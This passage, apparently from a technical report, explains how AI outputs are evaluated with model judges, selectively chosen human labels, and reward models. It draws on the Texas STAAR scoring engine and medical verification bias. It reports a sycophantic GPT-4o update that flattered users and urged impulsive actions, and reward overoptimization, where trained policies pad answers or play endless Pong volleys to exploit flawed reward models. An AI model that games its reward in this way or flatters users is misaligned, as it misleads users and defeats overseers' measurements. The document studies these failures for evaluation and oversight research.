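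In most of Dorner and colleagues' tests, using a model as a judge reduced the need for human labels by less than the limit allows. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbot answers. With yes-or-no verdicts, the judge less than doubled the effective number of labels in every case except when leading models of 2024 judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MMLU the factor was often well below two. Letting the judge give probabilities raised it somewhat, to slightly above two for one model that was 5 percent less accurate than the judge. These models are now old, but a better judge can exceed the limit only if it's also better than the models it evaluates.

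A judge saves fewer human labels when it makes the same mistakes as the model it evaluates. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model is right whenever the judge is. Whenever the model is wrong, the judge is wrong too and gives the same answer, so it approves every one of the model's errors. Dorner and colleagues show that in this case, adding the judge makes a set of human labels worth at most 1.125 times as many. Larger savings are possible where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, where developers have enough data to train a specialized judge, or where they use a strong judge to evaluate a cheaper model.

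### Correcting with the judge's error rates

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a different correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It uses the judge's sensitivity, the share of good responses that it accepts, and its specificity, the share of bad responses that it rejects. If the true share of good responses is θ, the judge's acceptance rate is

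acceptance rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (acceptance rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the first week of the invented service, sensitivity is 840/850, or 0.988, and specificity is 110/150, or 0.733. With an acceptance rate of 0.884, the formula gives 0.617/0.722, or about 85.6 percent, close to the earlier 85.4 percent.

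The operator has to estimate both error rates from human labels, and the correction magnifies any mistake in those estimates because it divides by a number smaller than 1. Lee and colleagues therefore ask when it is better to ignore the judge and just count the human labels. If the judge is equally good at recognizing good and bad responses, the correction can be better than counting only if the judge is right more than about 85 percent of the time. If the judge is right 90 percent of the time, the correction is better when between 17 and 83 percent of responses are good.

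For large samples, their general condition is equivalent to R² ≥ 0.5. R² is always below 0.5 under the conditions of the factor-of-two theorem, so when the judge is no more accurate than the model, this correction is always less precise than the human labels alone. The measurements are consistent with this. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini met it. In the invented service's first week, the correction gives 1,000 labels the precision of about 1,700, while the weighted correction gives them the precision of 2,700.

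The formula has an advantage over subtracting the gap when the labels come from a different set of responses than the one being evaluated. Suppose the operator keeps using the first week's labels after improving the model to 96 percent good responses. If sensitivity and specificity haven't changed, the judge now accepts 95.9 percent, and the formula correctly returns 96 percent. Subtracting the old 3-point gap would give 92.9 percent. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where the share of good responses differed between the labeled set and the test set.

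But the judge's error rates often change with the model. In the earlier example of the improved model, sensitivity fell from 98.8 to 95.8 percent because the judge wrongly rejected more good responses. An operator still using the old error rates would report about 92 percent instead of 96. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee found biases with one-time corrections that suggest such changes can be large. Labeling a fresh random sample avoids this problem, and the weighted correction is then the more precise choice.

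When labels are scarce, an operator can also restrict the judge's estimated error rates to set ranges. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, calculate these ranges from the human labels. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9 percent, and by up to about 30 percent when they also grouped responses by the judge's confidence. If the limits are fixed at the wrong values, the estimate has a bias that more data won't remove. When failures are rare, the most harmful mistake is a wrong estimate of how often the judge rejects good responses, since most responses are good.

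### When the judge's verdicts can't reveal its bias

These corrections are impossible without some trusted labels. An acceptance rate of 88.4 percent could mean that the judge is perfect and 88.4 percent of the model's responses are good, or that all the responses are good and the judge wrongly rejects 11.6 percent of them.

Comparisons between responses seem to offer a way out. Developers can add a term for length or elaborate wording to the Bradley–Terry formula, fit it to the judge's choices, and subtract the estimated effect. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that the choices alone can't separate this effect from quality. Let θ be a response's quality, let x be 1 if its wording is elaborate and 0 if it's plain, and let c be the strength of the judge's preference for elaborate wording. The judge's choices depend only on differences in

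θ + c × x

Suppose an elaborate response has quality 1, a plain one has quality 2, and the judge's bias adds c = 1.5 to the elaborate one. The judge then scores the elaborate response 2.5 and the plain one 2, so it tends to prefer the elaborate one. An unbiased judge would make the same choices if the elaborate response really had quality 2.5. Bias can be replaced by higher quality in this way for any number of responses at once, so collecting more comparisons doesn't help to estimate c. Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of real verdicts, where 26 times as many comparisons added no information about c.

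Software that reports a "debiased" score from such data has therefore relied on an assumption, usually that quality and elaborate wording are unrelated. Xu and colleagues built a test where this was true, and the adjustment raised the share of the best answers that five cheap judges found by 20 to 32 percentage points. On a set of summaries where people tended to rate longer ones higher, a similar adjustment for length reduced the share of top summaries found from 52 to 43 percent.

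An evaluator can supply the missing information by writing the same content in a plain version and an elaborate one. Any consistent preference between the two must then come from the wording. The evaluator can also use a few trusted comparisons, from people or a stronger judge, to test whether the adjustment improves the ranking. With 10 or more of these comparisons, the check that Xu and colleagues designed never switched on a harmful adjustment in 6,000 trials at each sample size. But even with 40 comparisons, it switched on a useful adjustment only 59 percent of the time. A preference for whichever answer comes first is easier to detect, because the evaluator can show each pair in both orders.

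### Why these numbers don't apply to training

The sample sizes in this section are for measuring one average. Each additional average needs its own labels. In the invented service, only about 70 of the week's 1,000 labels concern medicines. Even with the judge's predictions, the margin of error for medicines would be about 5 points, assuming the judge is as accurate on medicines as on other topics.

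Training a reward model is a different task, because the reward model has to score individual responses. Subtracting 3 points from the judge's average corrects the average, but subtracting 0.03 from every score doesn't change the differences between scores. A policy trained on the adjusted scores would learn the same things as before, including from the roughly 40,000 responses a week that the judge wrongly accepts. To correct those scores, the reward model has to learn which responses people reject, and neither Kim's floor nor the factor-of-two theorem gives the number of labels needed for that.

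Kim contrasts this kind of sampling with active learning, in which developers try to improve a model's later predictions by labeling the cases it is least certain about. Those labels may improve a reward model more than labels on random cases would, but on their own they can't correct the judge's average.

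## Which cases people still see

Active learning is one of several rules developers can use to choose which responses a person will label. Developers use other rules to catch bad answers before they do harm, or to follow up on complaints. Each rule makes some responses more likely than others to get a human label, and many rules exclude most responses entirely.

### Rules for choosing cases

The simplest rule sends people the cases on which the model is least confident. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, trace it to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that can decline to answer. Developers can measure confidence using the model's own probabilities, so a response with a 52 percent chance of being acceptable would go to a person before one with a 97 percent chance. They can also train a second model to predict whether the first will match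 a person's verdict.

A reviewer may find a low-confidence case just as hard as the model does, so a refinement called learning to defer also considers the reviewer's accuracy. Suppose the model is right 60 percent of the time on legal questions and the reviewer 62 percent, while on questions about manners the model is right 80 percent of the time and the reviewer 98 percent. Sending 100 questions about manners to the reviewer prevents 18 errors, while sending 100 legal questions prevents only two, even though the model is less sure about the law. To learn where the reviewer helps most, the system needs human verdicts on every training case. Leitão and colleagues point out that a team hired to review only the hardest cases can't supply them.

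Developers can also run several judges and send people the responses on which the judges disagree. This can expose a mistake that one judge makes confidently, but not one that all the judges share.

Users choose some cases themselves by complaining or clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These labels cost the operator almost nothing, but a user who is pleased with a wrong answer has no reason to complain.

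### Choosing labels for their training value

When the labels are for training, developers can estimate how much each human label would improve the data and buy the most useful ones. Miranda and colleagues' hybrid preference router, HyPER, sends selected comparisons to people and the rest to an AI for labeling. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) divide the labeling the same way in *Who Should We Listen to More?* to train a model for people with differing preferences.

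Their method first has a small model predict the probability, p, that a particular person prefers the first of two responses. Three larger models make the same prediction, and μ is their average. The method then scores each comparison by the squared error it expects in the small model's prediction:

score = μ × (1 − p)² + (1 − μ) × p²

If the small model is uncertain, with p = 0.5, the score is 0.25 whatever the others predict. If it is confident and the others agree, with p and μ both at 0.9, the score is 0.09. But if p is 0.9 and μ is 0.2, the score is 0.65, so this comparison goes to a person before the one with p = 0.5. A rule based only on the small model's uncertainty would not have selected it.

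Ding and colleagues also give extra weight to people whose preferences the model predicts badly and to any group the developer wants to favor. They prove that maximizing only average label quality can leave one group badly served, even when the budget was large enough to meet every group's requirements.

With these weights, true labels on 20 percent of the comparisons recovered 75 to 86 percent of the gap in predictive quality between a policy trained only on AI labels and one trained only on true labels. The method also did better than choosing the same number of comparisons at random. But the true labels were synthetic preferences assigned to fictional people. Real people answer less consistently, so their labels might recover less.

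### Selective labels and verification bias

Cases chosen well for training can still give a misleading picture of how often the judge is wrong. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the general difficulty, which is that data are selectively labeled when earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. For example, a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if it grants bail. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) expresses the consequence in symbols. Developers want P(Y | X), the probability of outcome Y for a person with features X, but a model trained on the observed outcomes estimates P(Y | X, D = 1), where D = 1 means that someone decided to let the outcome happen.

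D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision process it is supposed to improve. Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a partial solution to this problem, called contraction, which relies on some courtroom judges being more lenient than others. The algorithm starts with the defendants whom the lenient judges released and detains more of them until its release rate matches that of a stricter judge. Researchers can then compare the algorithm with the stricter judge on known outcomes. An AI judge that applies one fixed threshold to every response does not provide this variation in leniency.

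Medical researchers encountered this problem earlier and call it verification bias. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction for it in 1983. Cronin and Vickers illustrate the correction with a hypothetical cancer scan in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (2008). In their example, doctors use biopsies to confirm the disease, and mostly do them when the scan looks abnormal.

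| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Disease found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

The scan was abnormal for 50 of the 55 biopsied patients who had the disease, which suggests a sensitivity of 91 percent. But doctors biopsied three-quarters of the patients with abnormal scans and only a tenth of those with normal ones. Applying the disease rate among biopsied patients to all patients with the same scan result gives about 67 people with the disease and an abnormal scan (100 × 50/75) and 50 with the disease and a normal scan (400 × 5/40). The scan therefore detects 67 of about 117 cases, or 57 percent. This correction assumes that only the scan result influenced who had a biopsy.

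### An error rate that people can't see

Suppose the judge in the invented service now disagrees with people on 3.8 percent of responses, down from 5 percent in the earlier example. Most of these disagreements are in the 10 percent of responses it is least certain about.

| | Responses a week | Judge's error rate | Errors a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain tenth | 100,000 | 20% | 20,000 |
| Confident rest | 900,000 | 2% | 18,000 |
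| All | 1,000,000 | 3.8% | 38,000 |

If people label 1,000 responses from the uncertain tenth, they will find the judge wrong about 20 percent of the time, more than five times its overall error rate. An operator who understands the rule won't mistake this for the overall rate. A change among the confident responses is harder to guard against. Suppose a retrained policy starts to write a new kind of fluent but wrong answer that the judge confidently accepts, and the error rate in the confident group rises from 2 to 6 percent. The service now has 20,000 + 54,000 = 74,000 errors a week, or 7.4 percent. The overall error rate has almost doubled, but people still find the judge wrong on 20 percent of the responses they label, because they see only the uncertain ones.

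The operator can fix this by labeling 500 responses from each group, drawn at random within the group. People would find about 100 errors among the uncertain ones and 10 among the confident ones. The raw rate, 110 in 1,000, is wrong because the uncertain group is overrepresented. Weighting each error by the inverse of its chance of selection, as in Kim's method, corrects this. An error counts 200 times in the uncertain group (100,000/500) and 1,800 times in the confident group (900,000/500):

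100 × 200 + 10 × 1,800 = 38,000

This is 3.8 percent of the million. The standard error, the typical distance between such an estimate and the true rate, is

√(0.1² × 0.2 × 0.8/500 + 0.9² × 0.02 × 0.98/500) = 0.0059

or about 0.6 percentage points. If errors in the confident group then rose to 6 percent, the next week's estimate would be about 7.4 percent, with a standard error of about 1 point. The operator would probably notice the rise within a week.

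### When the chance of review is near zero

Reweighting becomes unreliable when one group has very few labels. If the operator labeled only 10 confident responses, each would represent 90,000, and one error would raise the estimated error rate for the whole service by 9 percentage points. Chang and Wiens (2024) note in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* that the variance of such estimates grows without limit as the chance of a label approaches zero.

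Cronin and Vickers show how imprecise corrected estimates can be in medicine. In their cancer example, finding one diseased patient instead of two among the 40 biopsied after a normal scan would raise the corrected sensitivity from 77 to 87 percent. They also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people and measured the test's AUC, the probability that a random patient with the disease scores higher than a random patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and this test's AUC was 0.75. When doctors verified 10 percent of patients, mostly those with high scores, the corrected AUC ranged from 0.58 to 0.86 in the middle 95 percent of 2,000 runs. This made the study about as precise as one with 100 patients who were all verified.

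The correction breaks down when a case has zero chance of being labeled, because it would have to divide by zero. The requirement that every case have some chance of a label is called positivity, and De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that it rarely holds for selective labels. A rule with a sharp threshold violates it by design. If people never see the confident 90 percent of responses, the labels imply only that the overall error rate is between 2 percent (the uncertain group's contribution) and 92 percent.

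When a model trained on the labeled cases is applied to the others, the pattern it learned may be reversed. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer explain how this happens with heart disease in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). Suppose 1,000 patients have normal-looking electrocardiograms (ECGs), but 100 of them have a disease that an ECG doesn't show. Doctors notice other symptoms and test 90 of those 100, along with 90 of the 900 healthy patients. Half of the tested patients have the disease, compared with 10 of the 820 untested ones, or about 1 percent. A model trained only on the ECGs and the test results learns that a normal ECG means a high risk.

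Schubert and colleagues found signs of this in hospital data. They trained three models to predict which patients would need a stent or bypass surgery, using the ECGs of patients who had undergone an invasive heart test. Among tested patients, the models' AUC was 0.74 to 0.77. Nobody had confirmed or ruled out coronary disease in the untested patients, so the researchers used serious heart problems within 30 days as a substitute outcome. For these patients, the AUC was 0.38 to 0.48, worse than guessing. The two outcomes differ, so the size of the drop is uncertain. However, models trained on types of heart attack that do show on an ECG still reached 0.68 to 0.71 among untested patients.

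User complaints could have a similar effect in the invented service. If people label polished answers only after a complaint, most of the polished answers they label will be bad. A reward model trained on those labels could learn to give all polished answers lower scores.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using expert consensus to fill in missing labels. Where experts nearly always make the same decision, the developer assumes they are right and uses their prediction as the label. The researchers tested this on reports to a child-abuse hotline, where officials learn the outcome only of the reports they investigate. The method made little difference in the real data, which contained few reports that call workers were almost certain to dismiss. In a partly simulated version with many such reports, a model trained only on investigated reports did badly on the others, and tests on investigated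 reports alone didn't reveal the problem.

The invented service can't use this solution by treating the judge as the expert, because it would have to accept the judge's confident verdicts, which nobody has checked.

### Retraining on escalated cases

Escalated labels can also affect the next version of the judge. If the operator retrains it only on uncertain responses, it may improve on those. But the new data won't include corrections of its confident mistakes, so it may keep making them with confidence, and the rule will keep failing to send them to people. Leitão and colleagues describe the same difficulty in fraud detection, where a model processes thousands of purchases a day and analysts review perhaps the hardest 5 percent. The system needs regular updates because fraudsters change their methods, but the analysts' verdicts don't come from a random sample of purchases.

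The reviewers can introduce their own errors. In *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines*, Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2022) study systems in which the people who decide the difficult cases also provide the training labels. They call such a pipeline closed because it has no independent source of correct answers.

Suppose seven of ten reviewers always judge American users' requests correctly but only guess on British users' requests, while the other three do the reverse. A reviewer chosen at random is right on 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 85 percent of American requests and 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65 percent of British ones. Keswani and colleagues prove that in this situation the 20-point gap doesn't shrink when the system trains on its own combined verdicts. A reviewer who judges British requests correctly may even lose influence for disagreeing with the majority.

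The proposed remedy is to use what the operator already knows about the reviewers. If the first British requests go to reviewers familiar with British usage, the system starts with better labels and can learn whom to trust. This works only if the operator suspects the reviewers' weakness in advance. A random audit by the same 10 reviewers wouldn't reveal it.

### The best labels for training and for measurement

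A human label that reveals an error in the judge's verdict is useful for training because it shows what to correct, but a label that confirms the verdict is just as informative for measurement. The table shows what different ways of allocating 1,000 labels would achieve in the invented service, with judge error rates of 20 and 2 percent. The standard errors are calculated from the human labels alone.

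| Uncertain responses labeled | Confident responses labeled | Judge errors found | Standard error of overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 200 | No estimate possible |
| 800 | 200 | 164 | 0.9 points |
| 500 | 500 | 110 | 0.6 points |
| 240 | 760 | 63 | 0.5 points |
| About 100 (random draw) | About 900 | 38 | 0.6 points |

The first row yields the most errors to learn from, while the fourth gives the most precise estimate. The even split is about as precise as a simple random draw and yields nearly three times as many errors. An operator who cares mainly about training could choose the second row, which keeps most of the corrections and gives a rough check on the whole service. Moving the last 200 labels to the uncertain group would find only 36 more errors, and the operator could no longer measure the overall rate.

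The number of errors found is only a crude measure of training value. Some cases are uncertain because people disagree about them, and the judge may learn little from a label on such a case. Ding and colleagues' score also shows that the most useful comparison can be one the model is confident about.

### Thumbs-up clicks and the GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

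OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the GPT-4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the primary reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

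Users choose whether to click, so these labels are selective, and OpenAI gives no figures on who clicks or how often. But selection was probably not the main problem. Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how two versions perform with different users. It looked at side-by-side preferences and patterns of use as well as clicks, and the results seemed good. A thumbs-up means the user liked the answer, and OpenAI notes that users can favor agreeable answers. If so, ratings on every response would have given the same misleading result.

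The better warning came from a much smaller group. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had reported that the model's behavior felt slightly off, although they didn't identify sycophancy, and the release process had no specific test for it. OpenAI chose to rely on the favorable numbers over a few subjective reports, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI has since promised to treat such behavior as a reason to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also plans to let some users opt in to early testing. This may reveal problems sooner, but these testers will be volunteers too, whose reactions may differ from other users'.

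### Who rescores Texas school essays

Texas combines random checks with escalation on a large scale. An automated engine scores the written answers in the state's standardized school tests, known as STAAR. To develop it, the state's education agency gathered 3,000 responses that had gone through two rounds of human scoring, according to The Texas Tribune (2024). Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes how the system handled 9.7 million answers in reading and language arts. The engine scored all of them, and people then scored 28.2 percent, which they received for one of three reasons:

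- The system had picked the answer at random, with a chance of about 10 percent.
- The engine had flagged it as unusual, for example because it contained many unfamiliar words.
- The engine's confidence was in the lowest tenth.

Human scorers don't see the engine's score, and their score becomes the final one. The engine's accuracy on short answers looks very different in the two selected groups.

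| Sample of short answers | Engine and human score match | Two human scorers match |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 87.1% | 84.8% |
| Low confidence | 72.5% | 78.9% |

In the random sample, the engine matched the final human score slightly more often than two people matched each other. Someone who saw only the low-confidence answers would conclude that the engine was clearly worse than a person. The low match rate on those answers suggests that the escalation rule works, since it sends people the answers that the engine scores badly.

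The agency retrained the engine on part of the random sample, not on the escalated answers, and then rescored everything. The retraining data was still somewhat selective, because it consisted mainly of answers on which two human scorers had agreed. This made agreement between people look falsely high, so the agency used the full random sample to measure it. The selection seems to have had little effect on the engine's own results, since the engine matched people on 87.8 percent of the short answers held back from the retraining data and 87.1 percent of those in the full random sample.

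The random sample also leaves out the roughly 10 percent of the 3.2 million essays that received an automatic zero and never went to a person. Most of these had eight words or fewer, or consisted largely of text copied from the test. Many of the zeros are hard to dispute. But the cutoff for copying is 80 percent of the essay, and there are no human scores to show how often a person would have given some credit for the rest of the essay.

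This gap may grow. People gave a zero to between 97 and 100 percent of the answers the engine flagged for unfamiliar words, and the agency suggests in its report that such answers might no longer need human scoring. That would save work, but if the agency also left them out of the random sample, it could no longer tell whether people would still give them zeros. Having people score even 1 percent of them would let the agency keep checking.

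According to the Texas Education Agency's description of its scoring process, at least 25 percent of answers go to people, and the agency uses their scores to monitor the engine throughout the scoring period. In September 2026, The Texas Tribune reported that an annual review had raised the scores of about 1.7 percent of more than 1.6 million exams. The agency said the engine had graded none of the changed answers. They came from questions where students type a number, word or phrase, while the engine scores longer answers.

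Schools can also ask for human rescoring. The Dallas school district did so for thousands of tests, and about a third received higher scores, according to the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*. That share may not apply to other tests unless the district chose these at random. A Texas judge who was not persuaded by the district's argument said that rescoring can show whether the engine and a person agree, but not necessarily which is right. In the 2024 random sample, two people gave different scores to about 15 percent of short answers, so some scores would probably have changed even if a person had done the original scoring.

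## Why a reward model becomes outdated as the policy changes

A policy in training changes its writing in response to the reward model's scores, whereas the Texas engine's scores have little effect on how students write during a round of testing. The reward model was trained on labels for responses from an earlier version of the policy, so it increasingly has to score text unlike anything people labeled. The resulting loss of accuracy is a form of staleness. A judge can also become unreliable because a vendor updates it or people's standards change, but here only the policy changes.

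### How training finds the reward model's errors

Suppose people compared answers of 100 to 200 words and tended to prefer the longer one because it left out less. Beyond 400 words, however, extra length is padding and makes an answer worse. If x is the length in hundreds of words, let the true quality, on the same scale as the Bradley–Terry scores, be

0.8x − 0.1x²

A simple reward model that can only draw a straight line learns roughly 0.2 + 0.5x from the short answers.

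| Length in words | True quality | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 200 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 400 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 600 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| 800 | 0.0 | 4.2 |

For answers of 100 to 200 words, the reward model's score is always within 0.03 of the true quality. A test on held-out labels would not reveal a problem, because those labels also describe short answers. But between an 800-word answer and a 400-word one, the model predicts that 88 out of 100 people would choose the longer answer, when only 17 would.

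Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the policy's answers get longer. The extra length improves them until they reach 400 words. After that, every extra hundred words adds another 0.5 to the score while the true quality falls, which is called overoptimization. By 800 words, the answers are worse than they were at the start.

Training also makes rare errors common. Suppose the reward model wrongly gives a top score to 1 response in 100. If a system writes 100 responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, there is a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99^100) that at least one is overrated. An error that affected 1 percent of responses now affects 63 percent of those that users see. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect over many small steps, because each step makes overrated responses more likely. It is harder to notice when the reward model underrates responses,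 because the policy stops writing them.

### Endless volleys in Pong

Researchers observed this problem before they used human feedback to train chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People compared pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and a reward predictor learned from their choices. They labeled clips throughout training, so they kept seeing the programs' recent behavior. The researchers requested labels most often at the start and cut the rate by about half each time the number of steps doubled.

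"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested whether the later labels mattered by training some predictors only on comparisons from the beginning of training. These predictors learned only part of the real reward, and the programs that maximized it sometimes behaved bizarrely. In Pong, where each player tries to hit a ball past the other's paddle, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of moves.

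A likely reason is that a beginner at Pong loses many points and wins few, so the early clips contained little information about winning. In this test a computer supplied the labels from the game's real score, so human error can't explain the result. Christiano and colleagues concluded that feedback needs to be "intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically" (RL is reinforcement learning).

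### How true quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a policy can move before its quality declines. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people, because human labels for so many measurements would have been too expensive. They trained smaller reward models on this "gold" model's preference labels, optimized policies for the smaller models' scores, and used the gold model's scores to check whether the responses had improved.

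They measured the policy's distance from its starting point by KL divergence. To calculate it, take each response that the new policy writes, find how many times likelier that response is than under the starting policy, and average the natural logarithms of these ratios. A KL divergence of 2 means that a typical response has become about seven times as likely. Write d for its square root. When the system wrote n responses and kept the one with the highest score, the gain in true quality followed the formula

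gain = d × (α − β × d)

With reinforcement learning, it followed

gain = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α determines how quickly quality improves at first, and β determines how quickly the reward model's errors cancel the improvement. In the first formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and falls to zero at d = 5. In the second formula, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

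Random noise in the reward model's scores can't fully account for this shape. If the noise varies as much as the true quality does, each extra point of score brings only half a point of quality on average. The score then overestimates quality, but under common assumptions about the noise, a higher score still means higher quality. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses moving outside the range of the reward model's training data. They illustrate this with answer length, and report that optimized policies in other experiments did write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

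In the same experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Above that, more comparisons led to higher true quality and less overoptimization. Four passes over one set of labels gave the same final quality as a single pass, while one pass over four times as many labels gave much better results. A penalty on KL divergence, which developers commonly use to keep the policy near its starting point, had the same effect as stopping the training early. It didn't improve quality at a given distance from that point, although this finding may depend on the training settings.

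Some newer methods train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the second formula also fits these methods when quality is measured by GPT-4's judgments. Correcting for length during training changed the trade-off between distance and quality, but it didn't prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

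A developer might hope to move the policy further by collecting many more labels before training starts. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculate how much this can help. If K is the KL divergence the developer allows and M is the number of comparisons, the largest possible gain is roughly proportional to

√min(K, log M)

When K is smaller than log M, moving further from the starting policy can still improve quality. Once K exceeds log M, the labels don't contain enough information to support further gains. Doubling the labels increases log M by only 0.69. If the invented service bought 104,000 labels before launch instead of 52,000, the square root of log M would rise by about 3 percent.

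In the experiments, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labeled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. This formula explained about 95 to 99 percent of the variation in the best quality reached. A formula without the square root fit almost as well, so the exact shape is uncertain, but in both versions each additional label adds less than the one before. The theory assumes that the developer chooses the pairs without any information about the responses' quality, so it doesn't limit what people could add by labeling the policy's newer responses as training continues.

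All these curves compare one model's scores with another model's judgments. Gao and colleagues point out that human labels have an additional weakness, because people sometimes choose a response that only appears to be what they want. The curves don't include the resulting losses.

### Giving old labels new weights

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows why even an unlimited number of old labels may not be enough when a reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly.

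In the example about answer length, no straight line fits the whole curve. The best line for answers of 100 to 200 words rises by 0.5 per hundred words, while the best line for 600 to 800 words falls by 0.6. A million more labels on short answers would determine the first line more precisely, but that line would still be wrong for long answers.

The general argument has the same form. Let θ_old be the reward model's settings that give the lowest average error on the old policy's responses, and θ_new those that give the lowest error on the current policy's responses. By definition,

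error of θ_old on current responses ≥ error of θ_new on current responses

In practice, the reward model is usually the best available for the responses it scores only until the policy's first update. After that, training continues with an outdated reward model, and the policy may never reach the best possible behavior.

The proposed solution is importance weighting, a statistical method in which each old comparison counts more if the current policy is likelier to write its two responses. For responses A and B, the weight is

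(P_new(A) / P_old(A)) × (P_new(B) / P_old(B))

where P_new and P_old are the probabilities that the current and old policies give each response. If two long answers are each 10 times as likely as before, their comparison counts 100 times. If two short answers are each one-fifth as likely, theirs counts 0.04 times. With enough data, the reward model then converges on the settings that are best for current responses, although nobody has labeled anything new. Retraining it after every policy update would take too much computing, so Ackermann and colleagues do so after every 100,000 training samples.

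They first tried the method on a toy problem in which the policy chooses a point on a plane. Standard training stalled as the reward model became less accurate, while three rounds with reweighting came close to the best possible result. They then trained small language models to summarize Reddit posts and answer short requests, using 278,496 comparisons labeled by a larger reward model. The table shows how often that larger model rated the trained policy's response above a reference response.

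| Task and policy | Standard training | Three rounds with reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Short requests, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Short requests, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

On one summary task, the method increased total training time by about 19 percent. When GPT-4.1 nano provided both the labels and the final judgments, the win rate rose from 57.0 to 70.4 percent.

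Much of this improvement probably came from moving the reference point of the KL penalty, not from the reweighting. The method resets the reference point to the latest policy in each round, so the policy can move further from where it started. In a test with one run per method, standard training won 59.6 percent of comparisons, moving the reference point alone raised this to 67.5 percent, and the full method reached 71.7 percent. The new reference point therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the gain. The remaining 4 points may be partly chance, because win rates typically varied by 2 or 3 points between runs.

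The weights in the language experiments were also nearly equal. Large weights make a reward model depend heavily on a few comparisons, so Ackermann and colleagues compressed them. Under their formula, a comparison whose responses were jointly a million times more likely under the current policy received a weight of about 1.002 instead of a million. One whose responses were a million times less likely received about 0.986. The toy problem used full weights, so it is better evidence for the theory.

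As with selective labels, reweighting has to give an enormous weight to a kind of response that people rarely labeled, and it can't help at all with a kind they never labeled. Ackermann and colleagues prove an upper limit on the reward model's error that grows in proportion to the largest weight. One of the limit's two terms shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels, so offsetting a tenfold increase in the largest weight would take 100 times as many labels. In the example about length, the labels cover only answers of up to 200 words, so no set of weights could show that quality falls after 400.

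The method also requires the old policy's probability for every labeled response. A team that downloads comparisons of responses from another company's model may be unable to calculate those probabilities.

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, also avoid new labels. Their reward model receives the policy's internal states along with its responses, and they update a small part of it at every training step. This raised win rates on a chatbot benchmark by 5.2 to 8.0 points. But each update treats the response the reward model scored highest as better than the one it scored lowest. If the reward model ranked the two wrongly, the update reinforces the mistake. Correcting it would require new information, such as fresh labels for retraining.

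### How long a trained judge stays accurate

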